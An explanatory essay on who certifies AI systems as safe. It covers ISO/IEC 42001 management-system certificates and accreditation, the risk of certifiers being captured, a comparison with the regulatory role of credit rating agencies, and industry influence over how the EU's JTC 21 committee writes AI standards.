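# Who certifies that an AI system is safe, and the power that certification gives

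## What certifying an AI system means, and who does it today

Certifying an AI system means that someone other than its user declares, on stated grounds, that the system is safe enough or meets a rule. Aircraft, electrical goods and company accounts have had outside certifiers for generations, but the practice is new in AI. The first international standard for certifying how a company manages AI appeared in 2023, and the rules for the firms that issue those certificates followed in July 2025. In the broad sense, a certifier is any private or public body that other people rely on to judge whether an AI system or company meets a standard. Because of that judgement, a hospital buys a system, an insurer writes a policy or a ministry lets a product onto the market. This reliance gives certifiers power over developers, which gives developers and others a reason to want power over certifiers.

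### Why outsiders rely on someone else's judgement

A hospital considering an AI assistant can try it for a month, but it will not learn how the assistant behaves on requests that nobody thought to make, or what the developer found in its own tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, point out that published test results seldom include the exact conditions of the test, and that readers cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. More openness would only partly solve these problems, because developers have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how a criminal might get help with a biological weapon, and they run some systems only inside the company, where customers cannot test them.

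Insurers price policies from records of past losses. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has a short record and could cause very large losses, so some insurers exclude AI harms altogether. Governments could in principle hire their own experts, but few people have both the technical and governance skills the work requires, and those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

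Competition also suffers when buyers cannot judge safety. A developer that pays for safety work has higher costs than a careless one that makes the same claims, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful one more. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to correct this by making the difference visible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has a stake in the argument because he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits but does not sell them. The economic reasoning holds regardless of his stake, but it assumes that audits will be credible, and buyers who cannot judge a system can rarely judge its certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts agree little on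 which risks matter most.

### Evaluation, audit, certificate, accreditation, licence

People use these five words loosely, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion about AI safety claims. A hypothetical company, Halden, sells hospitals an assistant that summarises patient records.

Before launch, Halden pays a laboratory to run two thousand records through the assistant and count how often a summary leaves out a drug allergy. The laboratory finds twelve omissions. This is an evaluation, a test of what a system can do or tends to do. An evaluation need not end in a verdict, and nobody has yet decided whether twelve omissions are too many. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of AI systems or the organisations that run them, and reserve "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. For example, if Halden advertises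 that it deletes records after thirty days, an outsider could verify this by inspecting its servers.

Halden then hires a firm to conduct an audit. The firm uses written criteria to examine how Halden builds, tests and corrects the assistant. It interviews engineers, reads incident logs, perhaps repeats the allergy test, and reports a conclusion. The audit is complete even if the conclusion is damning.

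If the conclusion is favourable, the firm may issue a certificate, a formal statement that Halden meets a named standard for a stated scope and period. The scope matters because it might cover the summarising assistant but not Halden's appointment-booking tool, or the way Halden develops software but none of the products it sells.

A sceptical hospital will ask why it should believe the firm. In accreditation, which some laws call designation, an authority examines the firm and recognises it as fit to certify others. Halden itself never receives accreditation.

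A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Suppose the law forbids selling record-summarising software to hospitals unless the health ministry approves it. Halden could then have excellent test results and a valid certificate and still have no right to sell its software. Lawmakers can also make the certificate a condition of the licence, in which case a private firm can keep the product off the market by refusing to certify it.

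### The chain behind a certificate

Certification involves a chain of organisations. A standard-setter writes the criteria, an accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, and the certifier audits the developer. The developer then shows the result to the buyers, insurers and officials who rely on it.

For AI, the most developed chain of this kind concerns management systems. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC (2025) define an AI management system as the connected elements of an organisation that set policies and objectives for providing, developing or using AI, and the processes for reaching those objectives. Certifiers must follow two further standards: ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. National accreditors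 apply both standards. They include the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, UKAS in Britain, and counterparts in Canada and India. The International Accreditation Forum links the accreditors so that a certificate issued in one member's country counts in the others, according to the *ISO 42001 FAQs* from the cloud company AWS.

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditor, NABCB, gives its assessors, reproduces many of the standard's clauses and so gives a good idea of what "competent" means in practice. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one on AI systems, plus 24 hours of training. The leader of an audit team should have taken part in three earlier audits of AI management systems, but three information-security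 audits are enough for up to two years after the standard's year of publication. These requirements are reasonable for examining a company's procedures but would be little preparation for judging whether a frontier model might deceive its testers.

Accreditation still gives some assurance that a certifier is competent and impartial. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reports that Jose Costa warned against cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, since nobody has checked those firms' competence or impartiality. Costa's own firm, MHM Advisory, was the first that Canada accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, so it gains if customers heed the warning, but he is right that the check is missing.

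### One certificate, from end to end

In January 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman Compliance, a commercial audit firm, issued it. Schellman was the first firm that ANAB accredited to certify against this standard, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (2024). Anthropic still lists the certificate among the credentials it presents to business customers.

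ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for certifiers, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate, so a leading developer was certified before those rules were final. Canada's accreditor likewise approved MHM Advisory using a draft of the standard. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now includes ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers, and British and Canadian accreditors apply it too.

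Schellman certified that Anthropic has a management system that meets the standard, with policies, assigned roles, risk controls and a routine for improving them. Anthropic listed rigorous testing to check that its models behave as intended as one element of that system. The certificate is evidence that a process for such testing exists and that an auditor found it in order, but not of how any model did in the tests. A company could in principle record a poor result, weigh it under its own risk policy, release the model and still conform. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the standard offers a framework and a checklist and does not mandate specific AI controls. The audit also does not determine whether the company obeys the law, which a note in the general rulebook expressly leaves outside a management-system audit.

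Certifiers state the limits of their certificates in writing. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere states that it in no way implies certification of the company's products, processes or services. Its scope includes products that run on other companies' models, accessed through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A-LIGN examined how Automation Anywhere manages its use of those models, and the certificate provides no information about the models themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate of this type to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

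Publicity about certification tends to claim more than the detailed terms support. The title of Anthropic's announcement described its certification as "for responsible AI". BSI (2026), a large British certifier, wrote that accredited certification lets organisations demonstrate that they develop and manage their AI systems ethically, but an audit of a management system cannot establish that.

The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year in between. AWS, certified in November 2024, passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Yearly audits may suit a management system, which changes more slowly than a model, but their infrequency is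 another reason not to read the certificate as a statement about the model now on sale.

Certifiers can certify AI products directly under other ISO/IEC standards. In its pilot, the Canadian accreditor tried both auditing management systems and reviewing particular AI products. Staff concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, and that in riskier settings certifiers should pair it with sector schemes that contain testable criteria, as food safety programmes do. The certificate is also optional for now for a leading developer. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists outside audits for security and privacy, but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

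### Three powers

A certifier can have the power to refuse certification, define what counts as safe, and see inside the company. It can also have some of these powers without the others, as the ISO chain shows.

Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, the certifier must keep for itself the authority to grant, refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. How much a refusal matters depends on what the developer loses. If Schellman had refused Anthropic, Anthropic would have gone without a credential, but it could have tried another firm. Microsoft got the certificate for its Copilot assistant from Mastermind, a certifier overseen by a different accreditor. A refusal matters far more where the law requires the certificate or where only one body can give it.

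The committees that write the standard hold most of the power to define safety. Auditors hold some too, because a general standard leaves them to decide what counts as an adequate control. The certifier must also confirm that the client's chosen scope includes every significant process and risk. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors set their own metrics. Companies could then no longer choose the tests they expect to pass, but the same audit firm would both set the criteria and judge whether a company meets them.

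Before the audit, a certifier must ask what information the client cannot show its auditors. The standard gives source code and raw data as examples. If the certifier decides it cannot do the job without that material, it must tell the client that the audit will not go ahead until the client arranges access. The certifier must keep what it learns confidential unless the client consents or the law requires disclosure. A certifier with deep access may therefore know of security weaknesses and trade secrets that no customer, competitor or ministry knows about, which makes it worth influencing for reasons unrelated to the certificate.

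### Capture

Capture occurs when a certifier, standard-setter or regulator comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to judge, or of another narrow group. It can happen without a bribe, since an auditor who hopes to keep a client may stop asking certain questions. Unlike an incompetent auditor, whose mistakes go in every direction, a captured auditor errs in somebody's favour, and better training will not correct that bias.

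Most existing safeguards guard against capture by the company being judged, which usually leads to an easy pass. The client pays the certifier, but under the rules that NABCB reproduces, the certifier may not also sell that client advice on managing AI or carry out its internal audits. The rules also say that anyone who has advised a client should normally wait two years before auditing it.

A government that captures a certifier can push its verdict either way. Officials might want a national champion to pass, or a company that has defied them to fail. They might also care more about the certifier's access to AI systems than about its verdict. A certifier that takes no money from developers can still depend entirely on the ministry that designates it.

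A rival firm seeking to influence certification wants criteria that its own products already meet and a competitor's do not, or a process so expensive that small firms stay out. This kind of capture is hard to spot because strict requirements and frequent refusals look like rigour. Under the general rulebook, certifiers must consult interested parties about the certifiers' impartiality without letting any single interest predominate, but this rule does not cover the committee that wrote the standard. Protecting a certifier from one captor can also expose it to another. For example, moving the work from firms paid by developers to an office controlled by a minister replaces dependence on developers with dependence on the minister.

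### Who makes safety judgements in late 2026

Developers still make most safety judgments about AI systems. They test their own models, write the published safety reports and usually decide whether to release, all while competing on speed and market position. They also hire outside evaluators to test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. These contracts are mostly one-off and private, and according to Brundage and colleagues, the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluator publishes. Some developers have begun to use embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with access closer to an employee's.

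Among the groups that assess AI systems, only commercial certification firms such as Schellman, A-LIGN and BSI regularly issue certificates, and they look least at what a model does. The evaluators who study models most closely usually don't certify them. Government testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have examined models before release and found safety problems that developers then addressed. Lawmakers have also considered private certifiers with public backing, most directly in California's SB 813. The bill provides for independent verification organizations, which are AI auditors that the state designates as competent to assess AI risks.

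## How a private opinion gains the force of law: credit ratings

A credit rating is a private company's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, from AAA down to D for a bond already in default. Ratings were once as optional as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is today, but over about sixty years US regulators attached legal consequences to them, until banks, brokers and insurers could hardly do business without them. After the ratings proved badly wrong in 2007 and 2008, Congress told the regulators to remove those consequences.

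### From rating manuals to bank rules

John Moody began grading railroad bonds in 1909, and for two decades investors were free to use or ignore his grades. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (Partnoy, 1999) dates the change to 1930, just after a crash in which the grades had proved unreliable. Federal Reserve examiners began using ratings to judge the bonds that banks held, and Gustav Osterhus of the New York Fed devised a formula that reduced a bank's whole portfolio to a single "desirability" number.

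In September 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, issued the first formal rule based on credit ratings. A bank could keep bonds rated BBB or higher on its books at the price it had paid, but had to write off part of the value of lower-rated bonds. Banks could still own those bonds, but the write-offs made them look poorer on paper.

The Comptroller went further in February 1936 and prohibited banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". The main text of the ruling mentioned no rating agency, but a note beneath it said that the terms "may be found in recognized rating manuals" and that a doubtful bond needed the support of at least two manuals. Of roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues, more than 1,000 failed the test. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that the agencies' past records did not justify giving them this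 role. Three months later the Comptroller told bankers in California that he had never intended to delegate responsibility for their investments to the rating services. But bond dealers soon found that they could almost never sell a bank anything rated below BBB. Issuers now wanted ratings before they issued bonds, whereas agencies had previously rated bonds afterward.

These early rules accepted any recognised manual, so they protected no particular agency. That changed in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, revised its rule on how much capital brokers must hold against a fall in the value of their bonds. The rule let brokers hold less against highly rated bonds. To prevent them from buying flattering ratings from firms set up to sell them, the SEC counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations",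 or NRSROs, a term it left undefined. Once a private judgement has legal weight, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. In AI certification, accreditors decide this, and unlike the SEC in 1975, they publish their criteria.

The economist Lawrence White (2007) describes how bank and insurance regulators also adopted the label, and how the SEC used it again in the early 1990s to define safe holdings for money market funds. By 1999, according to Partnoy, hundreds of rules and official releases relied on ratings, in fields from pensions to real estate. Fund managers and pension plans also wrote ratings into their own investment mandates. By the end of 2000 only three NRSROs remained: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. In Senate testimony, White (2009) described their judgements as having "the force of law".

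### Partnoy's regulatory licence

Partnoy says the agencies gained a "regulatory licence", meaning the value a private judgement gains when the law makes others depend on it, whether or not the judgement is accurate. Like the agencies' defenders, he starts from the premise that, without regulation, a rating agency depends on its reputation. Investors cannot investigate every bond themselves, so they value a grade they trust, and an agency that misleads them loses business.

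Suppose a rule favours investors who hold highly rated bonds. A high rating saves them money even if it is wrong, so they will pay more for the bond, and its issuer will pay for the rating, even if nobody learns anything from it. The agency is selling both information and legal permission. If the rule also limits whose ratings count, customers can get that permission only from approved agencies, which can therefore charge more than they could in a competitive market. These agencies still have a reputation to protect, but mainly with the regulator. Partnoy concludes that agencies in this position will put less effort into accuracy, and that this explains why the rating agencies grew richer from the 1970s onwards while, in his view, their ratings became less informative.

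He illustrates the argument with an imaginary meat inspector whose seal shoppers trust because it has always been reliable. The government then bans the sale of meat without a seal from an approved inspector. The inspector can now pass meat padded with fat and filler as long as the government does not withdraw its approval.

Partnoy does not think private certification always ends this way. Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded to test electrical goods, had earned consumers' trust by the 1920s without regulation backing its label. The US workplace safety agency later named it one of two approved testers for certain procedures, an arrangement one critic called a monopoly. The agency then opened the work to other laboratories, and by 1993 there were ten.

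### Did investors pay for information?

One objection is that ratings sold because they were useful. Moody found customers for twenty years before any bank rule mentioned ratings. W. Braddock Hickman's study of bonds from 1900 to 1943, which Partnoy himself cites, found that 10% of the debt in Moody's top grade defaulted, against more than 40% of the debt rated Ba, the grade just below Moody's equivalent of BBB. Recent figures look better still. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports that 3.94% of companies in the speculative grades (below BBB-) defaulted in 2024, against 0.03% of those in the grades above. S&P is assessing its own ratings here, but defaults are public and hard to hide.

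Partnoy argues that some of the correlation between low grades and defaults comes from late corrections, because agencies often downgrade a company after its troubles are public. He also argues that a downgrade can help cause the trouble it predicts, because it makes borrowing more expensive. When the agencies downgraded $1.1 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1991, the company's interest costs rose by $38 million a year.

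He also points out that investors had a better measure available in a bond's credit spread, the extra interest it pays over a comparable government bond. The spread should already reflect any information in a published rating. Yet American investors kept writing ratings into their contracts, which suggests to him that they wanted ratings for something besides information. He notes that similar contracts in Hong Kong used market measures.

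Late corrections cannot explain everything, because S&P Global's US data for 2024 show that every defaulter rated at the start of the year already had a speculative grade. Partnoy's evidence from timing is also weaker than it looks. Ratings did become more important after the rules of the 1930s and 1970s, but both sets of rules followed credit crises, when nervous investors would have wanted more information anyway.

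Still, both views can be true. An agency can rank bonds in the right order and yet rate them all too highly. It can also assess companies with decades of accounts carefully but be careless with a new product that brings in more money.

### When laxity pays

Opp, Opp and Harris turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). In the model, an agency chooses how much to spend on finding out which issuers are sound, and issuers pay it for high ratings. Investors are rational and know how careful the agency is, so a worthless rating never fools them. A 2010 version of the paper found that ratings can be informative even when issuers pay for them. If a high rating carries no information, investors pay nothing extra for the bond, and the issuer has no reason to buy the rating.

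A rule that rewards investors for holding highly rated bonds always increases the number of such bonds, but it can make ratings either more or less accurate. The rule makes each issuer that gets a high rating worth more to the agency. This encourages careful work, which identifies sound issuers the agency would otherwise have missed, but it also discourages careful work, which forces the agency to turn away weak issuers. If the reward is large enough, the second effect outweighs the first, and the agency stops investigating and sells high grades purely for their regulatory value.

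A much simplified example shows when an agency would switch from investigating bonds to rating them all highly. The agency has 100 bonds to rate, 60 sound and 40 weak, and investigating costs $2,000 per bond. If it investigates, it gives only the sound bonds a high rating, and investors' confidence in that rating is worth $10,000 to each issuer. If it rates every bond highly without investigating, the rating carries no information, so its value from investor confidence is zero. The agency can charge whatever a high rating is worth. Suppose a bank rule now adds a fixed benefit to every highly rated bond, whether or not the rating is accurate.

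| Regulatory benefit per bond | Agency's profit if it investigates | Agency's profit if it rates everything highly |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
| $5,000 | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $15,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,500,000 |

Above $10,000, the agency earns more by rating bonds without examining them. The banks know that such a rating tells them nothing about the bonds, so nobody has deceived anyone. They pay for it because it lets them hold less capital. The public, which the rule was meant to protect, is left with banks that hold weak bonds and too little capital.

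The example leaves out the possibility that the regulator notices lax ratings and withdraws the agency's approval. In the bottom row, laxity earns the agency an extra $200,000 a year. If its future business as an approved agency is worth $5 million, a 4% chance each year of losing approval cancels that gain. A regulator can therefore keep an agency honest even when the law makes its ratings very valuable, but only if the regulator can recognise bad ratings and is willing to withdraw approval when much of the market depends on the agency.

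### The failure of 2007 and 2008

Before the crisis, US banks stood to gain a good deal from high ratings on mortgage securities. These securities are claims on the payments from thousands of home loans. Some investors are paid before others, so even a pool of risky loans can produce some claims that look very safe. Under the bank rules in force from 2002, a bank needed about $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million if it held AAA securities built from the same loans.

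The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called the three rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It found that Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's did so about thirty times every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. According to the think tank Demos, Moody's profits quadrupled over the same period, and for five of those years it had the highest profit margin of any company in the S&P 500.

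It is harder to say how much of this the regulatory licence caused. The large regulatory reward and the many high ratings fit Opp, Opp and Harris's model, but the model assumes that nobody is fooled, and many investors in 2007 plainly were. The agencies also had poor data, since US house prices had not fallen nationwide for decades. The banks that assembled the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Under similar rules, the same agencies did much better at rating ordinary corporate bonds. The legal weight of ratings seems to have done the most harm where the product was new and hard to judge, and where a few large clients brought in much of the business.

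When investors sued, the agencies argued that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public interest, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects a newspaper editorial. Courts had often accepted this defence for published ratings, but in 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected it for ratings that the agencies had supplied to a select group of investors. The defence was awkward because banks and money market funds had to follow rules based on the ratings, so they could not treat them as just another opinion. When the US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, the company also argued that its public assurances of independence and objectivity were too vague for anyone to rely on, but the judge let the case go ahead.

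S&P settled in 2015, paying $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. At its 2023 rate, S&P's ratings business brings in that much in about five months. Moody's settled similar claims in 2017 for about $864 million. Neither company admitted to breaking the law.

### Taking ratings out of the law

In 2009 White proposed ending regulators' reliance on ratings and letting the professional investors who dominate the bond market choose their own advisers. Partnoy had proposed much the same ten years earlier, with credit spreads as the replacement. Congress largely agreed. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation, ordered every federal agency to find where its rules relied on credit ratings and replace that reliance with some other standard of creditworthiness.

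Regulators removed ratings from many rules. From 2013 national banks had to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer could meet its commitments, which ended the reliance on ratings that the Comptroller had begun in the 1930s. The SEC took ratings out of its capital rule for brokers at the end of 2013 and out of its rule for money market funds in 2015.

Another part of the reform collapsed within days. Congress had made it easier to sue a rating agency when an issuer quoted its rating in offering documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for asset-backed securities, and the market for new ones froze. The SEC then promised not to enforce the requirement. The agencies had avoided the new liability by withholding a service that the rules obliged their customers to use. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings*, Partnoy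 (2017) concluded that the reforms had failed and that regulators had thwarted Congress at every turn.

The market barely changed. SEC staff (2025) found that S&P, Moody's and Fitch accounted for 94.15% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, compared with 98.8% in 2007, and earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue. Government bonds make up most of the ratings counted, and the big three rate nearly all of them. Without government bonds, their share is about 79%. A smaller agency, A.M. Best, has the most ratings of insurance companies, and two others have won a good deal of business in asset-backed securities.

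Removing the big three's legal privilege hurt them less than it should have if that privilege had been their only source of strength. One explanation is that private rules had taken the place of public ones. According to the SEC's staff, investment contracts and fund guidelines often require ratings from particular agencies, in many cases the big three. Some bond indices include only bonds that certain agencies have rated, and funds that track an index have to buy what is in it. Index funds held 21% of the assets in long-term US funds in 2011 and 43% in 2021. No single investor gains much by rewriting its guidelines while everyone else still uses the familiar agencies. The costs of complying with Dodd-Frank itself may also have discouraged new entrants.

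The other explanation is that the law never entirely stopped relying on ratings. Section 939A bound federal agencies, but state officials regulate American insurers and still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs. Many of these are private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), a note from an industry group, reports that private ratings made up 42% of the securities filings that the state regulators' association reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, so the legal use of ratings can also help challengers to the dominant agencies grow.

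The association requires only that an agency be registered with the SEC, but federal law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. Neither authority was checking the quality of ratings, though each could assume that the other was. The association itself has warned of "blind reliance". In 2024 it adopted a procedure for challenging individual ratings and began planning a review of the agencies.

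### How far the comparison holds for AI

Rating agencies produce a record that anyone can check. S&P counted 153 corporate defaults worldwide in 2023 and 145 in 2024, enough to show within a few years whether its low grades are riskier than its high ones. An AI certifier whose job is to prevent catastrophes will have no such record. If ten certified developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, those fifty company-years are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of nearly 6% per company per year. A certifier that passed all ten without examining them would have the same record as a careful one. Reputation could therefore discipline AI certifiers less than it disciplined the agencies, even before any law gave AI certificates weight.

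The problem is smaller for common failures. If a certifier predicts how often an AI medical assistant will omit an allergy, hospitals can check the prediction within months. But accurate predictions about allergies would not show that the certifier can judge whether a model might help someone build a weapon.

The number of clients matters too. S&P has over a million ratings outstanding, so losing almost any one corporate issuer would do it little harm. A certifier of frontier models would have perhaps a dozen possible clients, and losing one could ruin it. SEC rules generally forbid an agency to rate a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. Under that limit, an AI certifier with ten clients paying equal fees could not work for any of them. The nearest parallel in finance is again the mortgage business, in which a small group of investment banks repeatedly brought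 deals to the agencies.

A rating scale also differs from a pass-or-fail certificate because it can express mild concern. An agency can move a company from A to A-, whereas a certifier that can only pass or fail a model must either overlook a mild worry or fail the model over it, and will probably overlook it more often than it should. Yet the 1936 ruling made BBB something close to a pass mark, because banks could buy bonds rated BBB or higher but not those rated lower. Finer grades for AI systems would give buyers more information, but if a law made one grade the threshold, developers and certifiers would concentrate on that grade.

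Regulators who took ratings out of their rules could use other evidence instead, including credit spreads and long records of defaults. AI safety has no market price, and insurance against AI harms is still too patchy for premiums to serve as one. A legislature that ties its AI rules to private certificates and later regrets it may have no substitute for the certificates.

### How much legal weight a certificate can carry

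Most of these dangers grow with the certificate's legal value, which lawmakers can set. Halden, the imaginary company whose assistant summarises patient records, can illustrate their options.

In its weakest form, a certificate only provides information. Hospitals may consult or ignore it, and Halden loses only some sales if the certifier refuses to issue one. Moody's grades worked this way before 1930, and Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does today. This is the top row in the example of the 100 bonds, where an empty rating earns nothing.

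A certificate can also serve as evidence in court. If the assistant leaves out a patient's allergy and the patient sues, Halden can produce the certificate to show that it took reasonable care. The patient's lawyers can question how thorough the audit was, and the court may give the certificate little weight. Halden will pay for this protection, but it will pay less for a certificate that lawyers could easily discredit, so the certifier still has a reason to be careful.

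A presumption of compliance goes further. The authorities treat Halden as having obeyed the law unless somebody proves otherwise, as they do in the EU for companies that follow certain official standards. That proof must come from a regulator or a patient who knows far less about the system than Halden does. Halden now saves money even if the certificate is unreliable, as banks did when a AAA rating reduced the capital they needed, so the certifier has a serious temptation to be lax.

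The certificate has the most force when the law makes it a condition of sale. Halden then cannot sell the assistant without it, so the certificate is worth as much to Halden as its entire profit from the product. The certifier can charge accordingly, and a refusal can close the business. Withdrawing a certificate also becomes harder, because hospitals that depend on the assistant would immediately lose it. Buyers can produce the same result without a change in the law. If every large hospital group and its insurer insisted on one firm's certificate, as bond funds insist on ratings from particular agencies, Halden could not do without it.

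## Who writes the standard that "safe" is measured against

An auditor has little say over the result if the standard already defines what counts as a pass. In the laboratory's test, Halden's record-summarising assistant left out a drug allergy in 12 of 2,000 records. At that rate, if a hospital group runs 100,000 records a year through it, the assistant will omit about 600 allergies. If one omission in a hundred leads to a wrong prescription that harms the patient, about six patients will be harmed each year.

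Suppose one standard defines risk as anything that threatens the company's objectives, and requires the company to reduce a risk when doing so is worth the cost. Halden expects to pay $50,000 for each injured patient, or $300,000 a year, and a fix would cost $1 million, so it records the risk, accepts it and passes. Another standard defines risk as harm to patients, and allows the assistant to miss allergies no more often than nurses do, which is four times in 2,000 records. The assistant missed twelve, so Halden fails. Both auditors saw the same omissions and applied their standards correctly.

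A lax definition of "safe" can let through more bad products than a careless auditor, because even honest auditors will pass every product that meets it. Whoever writes a standard therefore often has more power than the firm that applies it, unless the standard is too vague to determine whether a product passes. Halden's two definitions are simplified, but a similar disagreement divided the committee that writes Europe's AI standards.

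### How Europe writes an AI standard

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but does not define that level. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI is JTC 21.

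Anyone who wants a seat normally joins a national standards body, which may charge a fee, and asks it to appoint them. Experts then draft in working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers, not their countries. An officer of one national committee, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), estimated that twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. The drafting narrowed further in October 2025, when CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

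National delegations hold the votes. Each national body consults a "mirror committee" of its own members and takes a position to the European level. Before the final vote, a draft goes out for public enquiry, in which people from any member country can comment even if they don't belong to a standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC is one of four organisations that have a guaranteed right to take part and EU money to do so, but cannot vote. The others represent consumers, small businesses and environmental groups.

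A finished standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, how it would decide whether to cite a standard. Its officials will check that the standard covers the law's requirements, that others can reproduce its tests and that its wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting.

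The Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite it. The AI Act lets it replace a deficient standard with its own "common specifications", although in February it had no plans to do so. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after it has been cited.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 worked for universities or think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the 143.

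The list was incomplete, since the European Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts. Consultants may also be overrepresented, because they have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee. But when Corporate Europe Observatory presented its figures, the Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry held the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

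A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a survey that the committee's inclusiveness group began in March 2025. The results are on a platform open only to participants. Both counts could be roughly right, because much depends on how consultants are classified. If all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list called themselves independents, its corporate majority of 55% would become a non-corporate majority of 62%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them, so outsiders cannot tell whether "corporate" or "independent" is the fairer label.

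The national committees matter more for the vote, and some publish their membership. Industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch committee and more than half of those on the French and British ones. Civil society had two of the 89 British members and 4% of the French. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries supported the same view and then turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's head must present the position that the national committee has agreed.

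The Commission defended industry's role by arguing that translating a law into technical specifications takes people who have built AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the result. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups because they would exclude every AI provider. The standards bodies, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), stressed that large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs agree on the content together. Some of the weaker groups also hold important posts. The small-business organisation, for example, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

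Engineers' expertise is a good reason to let them decide how to measure bias in a hiring tool, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much bias job applicants must put up with. Engineers have no special knowledge of that, and their employers may save money if the limit is higher. JTC 21 has to deal with both questions, often in the same document.

### The fight over "risk"

JTC 21's progress chart showed that more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, and companies dominate ISO/IEC's committee even more than they dominate JTC 21. According to an expert who sits on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard to which Anthropic is certified. The Commission objected that the standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to health,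 safety and fundamental rights. The expert said nobody had challenged the ISO definition until JTC 21 had to use it to support a law.

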